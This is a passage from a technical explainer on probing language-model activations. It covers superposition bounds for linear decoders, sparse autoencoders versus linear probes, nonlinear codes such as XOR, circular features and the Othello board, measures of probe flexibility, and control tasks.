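| linear, necessary | $(k^2/\log k)\,\log(m/k)$ | 20,000 |
| linear, enough | $k^2 \log m$ | 138,000 |

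The proof that $k^2 \log m$ units are enough uses a random direction for each feature and the same direction as its probe. With $d$ units and entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, the overlap between two directions is an average of $d$ random signs, and the chance that its size exceeds $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. If every overlap is below $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features add at most $\varepsilon$ of interference, even if their contributions all have the same sign. A $d$ of order $k^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$ is enough to keep every overlap below that limit.

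The proof that linear decoders need so many units is harder, because a feature's probe can differ from its direction. We write $a_j$ for the direction of feature $j$ and $b_i$ for the probe of feature $i$.

1. Put all the overlaps $b_i \cdot a_j$ into an $m \times m$ matrix. Its rank is at most $d$, and the entries on its diagonal must be close to 1, because each probe has to read its own feature.
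2. A theorem by Alon (2003) states that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and very small entries everywhere else has a high rank. If $d$ is too small, every group of $m/(4k+1)$ features must therefore include a pair whose overlap is larger than $\varepsilon/k$.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then implies that these large overlaps pile up. At least one probe has large overlaps with $2k$ other features.
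4. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign. An input in which exactly those $k$ features are fully active shifts the probe's reading by more than $\varepsilon$, although the probe's own feature is absent.

Garg and colleagues also proved that passing the probe's output through a threshold or ReLU does not change the order of this requirement. ReLU helped in the one-unit example because the two features were rarely active together, but the theorem also covers cases in which features are active together.

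*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures of 920 and 20,000 and notes that a typical transformer layer, with 4,096 units, falls between them. This comparison is rough because the figures omit all constant factors and the dependence on $\varepsilon$. With the constants from the random-direction proof and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, about 2.2 million units are enough to guarantee linear recovery. That is more than one unit per feature, so the guarantee is useless at this size.

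The lower bound also has a condition that the example doesn't meet. It requires $\varepsilon > \sqrt{5}\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt{m}$, which is about 2.2 here, whereas a probe that always outputs zero is never wrong by more than 1. Garg and colleagues state a looser condition for yes-or-no features, $k < \sqrt{m}$, which the example meets, but that theorem leaves its constant unspecified too. The results show how the number of units must grow with $k$, but they can't establish whether 4,096 units are enough for a particular model.

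### What a probe has to avoid

The reading of a probe $b_i$ is

$$b_i \cdot h = \sum_j x_j \,(b_i \cdot a_j),$$

so it has to be nearly at right angles to the other features' representation directions. The formula does not contain the other probes, so the angles between probes do not matter in themselves.

Suppose two features have the directions $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The probes $b_1 = (1, -4/3)$ and $b_2 = (0, 5/3)$ read both features perfectly, since $b_1 \cdot a_2$ and $b_2 \cdot a_1$ are both zero. Yet the two probes have a cosine similarity of −0.8, and each has a similarity of only 0.6 with its own feature's direction. Haufe and colleagues drew the same distinction for brain recordings, between a filter (here, the probe) and a pattern (here, the feature's direction).

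Garg and colleagues took this to an extreme by adding one large vector to every representation direction and another large vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. The representation directions then all point nearly the same way, as do the probes, but each probe is nearly perpendicular to its own feature's direction. Linear recovery still works with a number of units on the same order. If the vectors' lengths must stay near 1, these effects disappear, and each feature's probe and direction nearly coincide.

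A high cosine similarity between two trained probes is poor evidence that their features interfere. A better check is to change one feature in the input while holding the other fixed, and see whether the output of the other feature's probe changes.

### Typical inputs and familiar combinations

The theorem on linear decoders covers every combination of $k$ features, including rare ones that interfere far more than usual. In the layer with 4,096 units and a million random directions, 100 randomly chosen features typically shift another feature's reading by about 0.16. If the 100 features whose directions overlap most with that feature's probe were all active together, they would shift the reading by about 6.

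Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, worked out what happens without the unlucky cases. Fix a set of $k$ active features, draw all the directions at random, and read each feature along its own direction. Without other noise, every reading is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

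The number of units required grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$, because interference from randomly directed features partly cancels. For a million features with 100 active, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the full formula, including constants, gives about 15,300 units. Vompa's simulations suggest that the formula is somewhat conservative.

Neither the directions in a trained network nor the combinations of features in real text are random. Prieto and colleagues studied the effect of both by training small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of which common words appear in Wikipedia passages. Words that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", ended up with similar directions. When both words are present, the interference between them strengthens the reading of each. If the features are so correlated that they vary along at most $d$ independent directions,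 a linear decoder can recover all of them perfectly.

The networks used this arrangement more when they had few units or when training penalised large weights. With more units, networks trained on 12 artificial features used opposed pairs instead, which need a ReLU to remove the interference.

A probe that benefits from correlations can fail when they change. In the earlier example of three features in two units, suppose the feature values always add up to 1 in the training data. Because the total is known, the linear probe $\tfrac{2}{3}r_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}$ recovers the first feature exactly, and it scores an R² of 1 on any test set in which the values also add up to 1. But for the input (0.3, 0, 0), whose values don't add up to 1, it returns 0.53 instead of 0.3.

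### Testing new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on artificial data, where they knew the true features and directions. Each active feature had a random value between 0 and 1, and a random matrix compressed the features into fewer units. The task was to decide whether feature 1 was above 0.5. In the training data, whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list. In the out-of-distribution test, feature 1 was always active and the other active features came from the second half. Guessing would be right about half the time.

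Researchers have compared linear probes with two kinds of nonlinear readout. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild activation vectors from a longer list of numbers, its latents, most of which are zero for any given input. Its encoder computes each latent by applying a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the units' activations. Its decoder multiplies each latent by a learned direction and adds the results. These directions make up the dictionary. A researcher can then train a linear probe on the latents instead of the raw activations.

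Sparse coding also uses a dictionary, $W$, but has no fixed encoder. For each activation vector, it searches for the list of latents $z$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - Wz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|,$$

so that each latent can take account of the others. This takes more computation, but it is close to the kind of decoder that needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ units. Standard sparse autoencoders don't have this advantage. Vompa points out that their encoders apply a nonlinear function to one weighted sum at a time, so the limit that Garg and colleagues proved still applies to them.

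An oracle version of sparse coding, which received the true directions, was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. The activations therefore contained enough information to solve the task. When sparse coding learned its own dictionary, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for linear probes. With more features, it was less accurate than the linear probes. At 10,000 features, the average correlation between its latents and the true features was about 0.3, even on familiar combinations. Probes on sparse autoencoder latents had no consistent advantage over probes on the raw activations at any size.

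Barin-Pacela and colleagues have published two explanations for the sparse autoencoders' failure. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they blamed the encoder, saying that replacing it with a search for each input substantially improved performance, even with the autoencoder's own dictionary. In their revised text, the source of the results above, they blame the dictionary, reporting that many of the learned directions were substantially wrong and that replacing the encoder made no meaningful difference. The revised explanation fits the results better, since sparse coding succeeded at every size with the true directions but not with a learned dictionary.

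The 83% figure may also reflect how the probe was trained. During training, feature 1 always appeared with the same half of the list, so a linear probe could partly rely on those other features. Some of its errors on the new combinations may come from this reliance, and a linear probe trained on every combination might do better. The result shows that a probe's training data can hide a problem, but it does not measure how linearly accessible feature 1 was.

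### Sparse autoencoders on real activations

The differences nearly disappear in real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the same methods on eight text-classification datasets, using activations from the 12th layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, and averaged each method's results over three random seeds.

| Readout | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| linear probe on raw activations | 95.62% |
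| probe on sparse autoencoder latents | 94.63% |
| probe on sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 95.79% |

Sparse coding beat the sparse autoencoder on all eight datasets and beat the linear probe on six, but its average lead over the linear probe was only 0.17 percentage points. The lead was the same size on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no datasets, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. They trained logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared this with five methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

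To avoid selecting methods on the test data, they imagined a researcher who picks the method with the best validation score for each dataset. They then measured whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to the researcher's options improved the test AUROC. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding the probes gave no meaningful average gain with scarce or unbalanced data either. With noisy labels, where validation scores are unreliable, they compared one sparse autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

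They also tried eight datasets whose test inputs differed from the training inputs, for instance in language. Logistic regression on the raw activations usually performed better. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

A weak baseline can make sparse autoencoders look better. When Kantamneni and colleagues let sparse autoencoder probes use every token in the input but limited the baselines to the last token, the sparse autoencoder probes outperformed the baselines on 19.6% of datasets. When they gave the baselines a good way of combining tokens too, that figure dropped to 8.7%.

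One exception was a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where three language models acting as judges disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent matched the judges' majority verdict considerably more often than logistic regression trained on the original labels. The latent may have reproduced fewer labeling errors because it had less freedom to fit the labels.

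These results are good evidence that a linear probe on raw activations is a strong default, but weaker evidence against superposition. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage, and that better-tuned sparse autoencoder probes might improve the results. If the learned dictionaries are poor, as they were in the artificial data, the comparison tests the dictionaries more than the idea behind them.

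Better encoders may also help with real activations. Vompa replaced the activations in one layer of Qwen3-4B with reconstructions from different sparse autoencoders. Reconstructions from a standard autoencoder raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. Those from an autoencoder that finds latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before finding the next, raised it by 0.041. Each autoencoder learned its own dictionary, though, so the improvement could have come from the encoder, the dictionary or both.

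### Why ordinary test sets cannot settle the question

Most probing studies split one dataset at random into training and test examples, so features that occur together in one set also occur together in the other. If a linear probe detects sentiment partly from the features that usually accompany it, those features help just as much on the test set. A score of 95.62% therefore doesn't show whether a feature is linearly accessible in every context or only in familiar ones, and neither does the small gap between linear probes and sparse coding on Gemma-2-2B.

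Kantamneni and colleagues' tests that change the language don't resolve this either, because changing the language alters the inputs in many ways at once. Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge that their results on real activations cover only familiar combinations of concepts, and they report that no public benchmark holds out known combinations in natural text.

A researcher could run a small version of such a test with two labelled features, sentiment and language. They would train a sentiment probe on positive and negative English reviews but only positive French ones, then measure its AUROC on French reviews of both kinds. A low score could mean that the probe has learned to treat French as a sign of positive sentiment. To check, they would train a second linear probe on all four combinations of sentiment and language and test it on new French reviews. If the second probe does well,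 sentiment is linearly accessible in French and the first probe's training data caused the failure.

If the second probe also does badly, even with plenty of examples, the next step is to train a nonlinear probe on the same data. A much better score would be consistent with superposition, but also with a feature that has no single direction because it lies on a curve or depends on a product of other features. A linear probe that passes this test could still fail on less familiar combinations, because the test uses only two labelled features, far fewer than the hundred or so active ones in the theoretical examples.

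## When a feature is encoded nonlinearly

Superposition can hide a feature from a linear probe even when the code is linear. Other features have no linear code in the layer, so a linear probe fails even if the layer has far more units than features. The standard example is the product of two binary features, also called XOR ("exclusive or").

### The product of two features

The earlier two-unit example included this feature, which is whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ agree. If we call the two values $a$ and $b$, the feature is $y = ab$. Suppose each value has its own unit. Knowing one value alone doesn't help predict $y$, so each unit has zero correlation with $y$, and a linear regression on both units has an R² of 0.

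As before, a threshold can get three of the four cases right, for instance by answering +1 only if $a + b$ exceeds 1. Training a probe does not favor this rule, because the log-loss is lowest when all the weights are zero. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, embedded this example in 64 units, and their linear probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 50.1%. The AUROC of any weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ is exactly 0.5. A linear readout can therefore be up to 75% accurate even though none can rank the two classes better than chance.

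Giving the probe the product $ab$ as an extra input solves the problem, but the right product depends on the axes. After a 45-degree rotation, the units are $h_1 = (a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $h_2 = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. Their product is always zero, so adding it does nothing. The squares now contain the answer:

$$ab = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(h_2^2 - h_1^2\right).$$

A quadratic probe, which weights the units' squares and pairwise products as well as the units themselves, decodes the feature perfectly in both cases. Lee and Kondor's quadratic probe scored 100%.

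### Features that need several dimensions

A feature that a one-output linear probe misses may still be linearly accessible. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for such features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped similar directions in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in order. Days and months did the same in Mistral 7B.

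A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or that are never active together. A two-dimensional "location" feature is reducible if latitude and longitude vary independently. A circular feature is irreducible because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that these models use circular representations of days and months to do arithmetic with them.

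The paper's title has caused some confusion about whether circular features are nonlinear. Engels and colleagues agree that they are linear in one sense, since each circle lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace and a linear probe with two outputs can read a point's position on it. They are nonlinear only in the sense that each needs more than one dimension.

Suppose a layer encodes the months only as twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. A straight line can separate any run of consecutive months from the rest, so a linear probe can read whether a month is in summer. But no line comes close to separating odd-numbered months from even-numbered ones, because they alternate around the circle. A linear probe therefore can't read that feature, even though the layer encodes it.

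Lee and Kondor tested this pattern with $2N$ points on a circle and alternating labels, for $N$ from 2 to 8. Polynomial probes of degree $N-1$ scored at chance, while those of degree $N$ scored at least 0.985 on new points. The four-point case is XOR again. Telling odd months from even ones on a circle of twelve would take a polynomial of degree six.

### Magnitudes and syntax

Linear readouts can fail because of how a recurrent network encodes a feature. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained networks with gated recurrent units, which update a fixed-length activation vector after each token, to memorise and repeat sequences. Some of the networks encoded a token's position in the sequence in the magnitude, rather than the direction, of its contribution to the vector.

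A single unit is enough to show how this can work. Let two tokens $s_1$ and $s_2$ each be +1 or −1, and store them as

$$h = s_1 + 0.1\,s_2.$$

The activation $h$ can be 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 or −1.1. Its sign gives the first token. The best linear prediction of the second token has an R² of only 0.01, because the first token accounts for nearly all the variation in $h$. A nonlinear decoder can subtract the sign of $h$ from $h$ and read the second token from the remainder. Csordás and colleagues compare their networks' codes to an onion, in which any single direction cuts through several layers.

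The onion was the only solution found in networks with 48 or 64 units. Networks with 128 units or more stored the token at each position in its own linear subspace, though these codes were also compatible with an onion-like mechanism. A shortage of units may therefore encourage the onion code, but the evidence comes from one artificial task.

The evidence for nonlinear codes of syntax is less direct. A structural probe, introduced by Hewitt and Manning in 2019, learns a matrix $B$ for which the squared distance

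$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$$

matches the number of steps between words $i$ and $j$ in the sentence's grammatical tree. The field calls this probe linear because $B$ is a linear map, but the distance is already a quadratic function of the activations.

*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White et al., 2021) replaced the dot products behind that distance with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a measure of similarity that falls off exponentially with squared distance. The new probe outperformed the linear one on BERT in every language tested, with no additional parameters. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (Pal and Pawar, 2024) simplified the design and also found the RBF probe more effective than the linear one.

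White and colleagues suggest that the RBF kernel works because it resembles BERT's attention layers. They also acknowledge that comparing probes with equal parameter counts is fair only if parameter count is a good measure of a probe's complexity. If it isn't, the RBF probe could be performing better because it is more flexible.

### The Othello board

The best-known apparent example of a nonlinear code depended on how researchers had labelled the feature. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with 512 residual dimensions on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The input was only the list of moves, without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after.

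They then trained probes to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, only a little lower than on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer had an error as low as 1.7%, compared with more than 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model had a nonlinear representation of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model and introduced relative labels, "mine" for pieces belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. Black pieces are therefore "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones.

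| Readout | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| most common colour for that square and move number | 61.8% |
| linear probe, black/white/empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 90.9–99.6% |

A piece's color is the XOR of whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. If $m$ is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and $p$ is +1 when black is about to move and −1 otherwise, then $mp$ is +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one. A layer can encode both $m$ and $p$ linearly without making their product linearly accessible.

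This also explains why the linear probes for colour levelled off near 75%. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each piece at random would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probes had probably learned little beyond which squares were occupied, which Nanda and colleagues found a linear readout could detect with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step.

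The later study is consistent with the earlier scores, because colour is not linearly accessible in this model. The mistake was to assume that the model encodes the board by colour, when ownership is more useful for predicting legal moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules depend on which pieces belong to the player about to move, and it also reports 90.8–99.5% accuracy with ownership labels.

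Nanda and colleagues found support for the new description by changing the model's activations. They added a "mine" or "yours" direction to flip a piece, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, against 0.12 with Li and colleagues' more complicated nonlinear edits and 2.72 with no edit.

Fitting the linear probe separately on odd- and even-numbered moves could have exposed the problem earlier. On odd-numbered moves, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe for colour should succeed. It should also succeed on even-numbered moves, with its weights for black and white swapped. When a nonlinear probe does much better than a linear one, it is worth splitting the data by other variables, such as whose turn it is, and refitting the linear probe on each part. If the probe succeeds on each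 part but fails on the full dataset, this suggests that the label combines two simpler features.

### Structure among the linear directions

Even after the relabelling, a separate linear probe for each square treats the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for common structure among them. Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each state, and a linear map that turns the activations into a matrix $B(h)$. The score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

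$$r_s^\top B(h)\, f_c.$$

For each square and state, this score is still a weighted sum of the activations, so the probe is a linear probe whose directions have to share parts. It reached 99% accuracy with about 58% as many parameters as the separate probes. The learned vectors for the squares formed a surface that reflected the rows and columns of the board. The researchers suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure.

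Most of the saving in parameters arises simply because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Three states therefore need only two directions per square, or 128 in total, and the smaller probe uses the equivalent of 104. The squares share some structure, but much less than you would expect from the 58% figure. The layout of the square vectors is more interesting evidence, because the probe's design included no information about which squares were neighbours.

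### Raising flexibility in steps

If relabelling and extra outputs don't close the gap, the next step is to try a nonlinear probe. It's better to start with a linear probe, increase the flexibility gradually and plot the test loss at each step than to train a single large network. The large network's score alone doesn't show how much flexibility the feature required.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, turned this curve into a score called explicitness. Let $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_T$ be increasing levels of flexibility and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_T$ the test losses of probes at those levels. Let $\ell_{\min}$ be the lowest of these losses, reached at level $t^*$. Then

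$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{t^*}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(\ell_{t-1}+\ell_t) - \ell_{\min}\right](\kappa_t - \kappa_{t-1})}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\kappa_T-\kappa_1)(\ell_{\text{base}}-\ell_{\text{best}})}.$$

The sum is the area between the curve and its lowest point. The denominator scales this area using the loss of a simple baseline, $\ell_{\text{base}}$, and the best possible loss, $\ell_{\text{best}}$, which is usually 0. $E$ is 1 if the simplest probe already reaches the lowest loss, and 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from the baseline to the best possible value.

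The examples below use five equally spaced levels, with a baseline loss of 1 and a best possible loss of 0.

| Test losses, from the simplest probe to the most flexible | Lowest loss | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | −0.75 |

The second row could be a linear feature with noise. Its explicitness is perfect even though no probe fully recovers the feature, so explicitness should be reported with the lowest loss. XOR would produce the third row if the second level were a quadratic probe.

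Explicitness also depends on the type of probe. Eastwood and colleagues mixed the factors behind a set of robot-arm images, such as object colour and camera height, into a code that spread each factor over all the units. The code's explicitness was 1.0 with small neural networks as probes, but 0.72 with random forests, which split on one unit at a time. A low score can therefore result simply from using a probe that splits along the neuron axes on a code that isn't aligned with them.

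The area under the curve also depends on whether flexibility, measured by parameter count, is plotted on a logarithmic or a linear scale. Eastwood and colleagues found that this choice left the ranking of representations mostly unchanged, except for raw pixels. Neural networks have no agreed measure of flexibility, so it makes sense to publish the whole curve and use explicitness only as a summary.

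Across 30 learned representations, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with performance on 14 further tasks. This high correlation is unsurprising, because the tasks used linear predictors to estimate weighted sums of the same factors or to classify whether a factor was above its median. A representation that makes the factors linearly accessible was bound to do well on them.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the explicitness measure to four properties of sentences, including tense and sentiment, in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Explicitness was high for sparse autoencoder latents but not for the original activations. This may be partly because there are many more latents than units. Eastwood and colleagues found that longer codes tend to score higher because a linear probe on them has more weights to fit.

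### Restricting the probe by symmetry

Lee and Kondor offer a way to choose a probe family before looking at any scores. They imagine two language models that give identical outputs for every input, each by applying a linear map to its final activations. Under mild conditions, one model's final activations must then be an affine transformation of the other's, meaning an invertible linear map plus a constant shift. A probe family that describes the representation itself should work equally well on both.

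Lee and Kondor add a second requirement, that the probes form a finite-dimensional linear space, so any weighted sum of two probes is also in the family and a fixed, finite number of coefficients describes each probe. They proved that the only nonzero families of continuous functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. The smallest useful family is therefore the linear probes, and the next is the quadratic probes.

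A probe that picks out a few products of units fails the test, as the rotated XOR example showed. In one experiment, a quadratic probe reproduced its scores almost exactly when carried over to 20 transformed versions of the activations. But a probe restricted to 50 chosen terms averaged an R² of −18.3 when it had to keep the same terms after the transformation.

Full quadratic probes get large quickly. With 64 units they have 2,145 coefficients per output, and with 4,096 units about 8.4 million. Lee and Kondor therefore prefer a smaller quadratic probe that multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear part:

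$$f(h) = (v_1 \cdot h + b_1)(v_2 \cdot h + b_2) + w \cdot h + c.$$

With 4,096 units this takes about 12,300 numbers, and affine transformations leave the form intact.

The theorem is a weaker argument against small neural networks than it may seem. A network with a fixed number of hidden units also keeps its form under affine transformations, because its first layer can absorb them. The theorem excludes it only because the sum of two such networks generally needs more hidden units. But adding two of these small quadratic probes generally doesn't produce another of the same form either. Symmetry rules out probes tied to particular units, but the preference for polynomials over small networks comes from the definition of simplicity. The symmetry is also exact only for the final activations, and Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have different symmetries.

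The main language experiment tested whether probes could detect if a subject and a verb agree in number. It used 30 linear probes trained on the activations at single words. A linear combination of their scores for the subject and the verb reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76 in three Pythia models, while the small quadratic probe reached 0.90 to 0.96. A full quadratic probe fell in between because it overfitted, with a training AUROC of at least 0.995.

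The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the models never processed them together. The models encoded each word's number, and the probe computed whether the two matched. The result is therefore not evidence that the models encode agreement nonlinearly. It shows how a flexible probe can do part of the task itself, a problem the next section covers.

### Whether linear accessibility is the right criterion

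The main argument for linear probes is that the network uses its own activations in a similar way. Each neuron in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of them, so it can use a linearly accessible feature immediately. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) quotes Nanda and colleagues' suggestion that world knowledge is often encoded linearly because multiplying by a weight matrix lets each neuron select its own set of linear features. Linear readouts are also easier to trace, because a linear probe's score on the residual stream is the sum of contributions from each earlier component.

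The argument against is that the next layer doesn't stop at the weighted sum. Two neurons with ReLU are enough to read XOR:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)$$

is 2 when $a$ and $b$ agree and 0 when they differ. One MLP block can therefore turn this nonlinear feature into a linear one. Attention goes beyond weighted sums too, because it compares tokens by multiplying weighted sums of their activations. And the recurrent networks that used the onion code could evidently read it, since they repeated their sequences.

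Relying on linear methods can also make the linear representation hypothesis look better supported than it is. Csordás and colleagues note that causal studies of neural networks typically intervene only on linear representations. In their survey, Lee and colleagues similarly criticize studies that justify a method by assuming linearity but don't test nonlinear alternatives, which might have given stronger results.

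Linear accessibility seems the right criterion for claims about what the next layer can pick up in one step, but it is too strict for claims that a layer lacks a feature. Eastwood and colleagues similarly argue that how easy a representation is to use depends on what will use it. When a layer may carry a feature that a linear probe can't read, probing the following layers can help. If the feature is linearly accessible one layer later, the network has probably computed it from the earlier activations, whatever form it had there.

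### How large the gap is in practice

In Othello, switching from a linear to a nonlinear probe for colour raised the best accuracy by almost 24 percentage points. The gap is often much smaller, even when the label is an XOR. Lee and Kondor detected responses that complied with harmful prompts or refused harmless ones by combining a score for whether the prompt was risky with a score for whether the model refused it. A linear combination of the two scores had an AUROC of 0.906, and a small quadratic probe had an AUROC of 0.976.

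Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, studied spatial relations in the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found a gap that changed with depth. They trained probes to identify which of 16 relations a caption described from the activations at its final token, then changed one word or phrase in the caption, for instance from "on" to "beneath". The score is the share of edited captions for which the probe predicted the new relation, minus the 1/16 expected from guessing. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on a bag of words, a count of each word in the caption.

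| Input to the probe | Linear probe | Two-hidden-layer MLP |
|---|---|---|
| layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| layer 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| layer 12 | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| bag of words | 0.359 | 0.218 |

The MLP scored considerably higher than the linear probe in the early layers, but no layer reached the linear bag-of-words score. In the last layer, the probes differed by only 0.02, well within the uncertainty from 242 test captions. Garg and Shani concluded that the final-token activations had mostly lost the relation rather than encoding it nonlinearly.

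The bottom row weakens that conclusion somewhat. An MLP can in principle do anything a linear probe can, but here it did much worse on the word counts. With only about 1,200 training captions, it evidently failed to learn a rule that logistic regression found. It could have missed a nonlinear code in CLIP for the same reason, and Garg and Shani don't entirely rule one out. Moving the probe made a far larger difference than changing its type. A linear probe at the tokens of the relation scored 0.930, close to the maximum of 0.938.

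Nonlinear probes can also raise accuracy without changing a study's conclusions. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of someone turning around in a room and probed for the direction the person was facing. With linear probes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had also trained on images, scored higher than the text-only LLaMA2-7B. Its accuracy rose up to layer 20 and then declined. MLP probes raised the accuracy for both models but changed neither the ranking nor the rise and fall across layers, so Yang and colleagues used linear probes for the main results. That choice is reasonable for comparing models and layers, but the linear scores would underestimate how much a layer encodes about the direction, since the MLPs recovered more.

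## Checking that the score reflects the network

A probe can also score well for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned, and no single control catches all of them. A flexible probe can do part of the task itself, as in Lee and Kondor's subject–verb experiment. A high score can also come from wording that reveals the answer, or from an architecture that passes on most of its input even before training.

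### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself by giving it a second, meaningless task. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. If "cat" drew the tag for past-tense verbs, every "cat" counted as a past-tense verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag.

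Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one small hidden layer, chosen for selectivity | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real tags is no evidence of a nonlinear code. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training examples and a well-chosen penalty on the weights each improved it.

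A flexible probe with low selectivity can still be useful. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on a harder task, predicting which word each word attaches to in the grammatical tree. Even after they tuned every probe for selectivity, the most accurate one was a neural network. They concluded that simpler probes probably miss some of ELMo's information about syntax.

The control score also depends on the representation. If a layer gave each word its own unit, even a linear probe could memorise any tag for any word it had seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that had been the most selective in its other tests. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, a gap that would have made it the least selective. A high control score can therefore result from activations that identify words clearly or from a probe that memorises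 well.

Barez and colleagues seem too generous when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. If every positive review in a dataset ended with an exclamation mark, a probe that detected the mark would score perfectly on sentiment and badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high.

A more useful control keeps the suspected shortcut and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation vector from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gave all the vectors at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffled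 the real labels among vectors at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position can't explain their whole score.

### Shuffled labels

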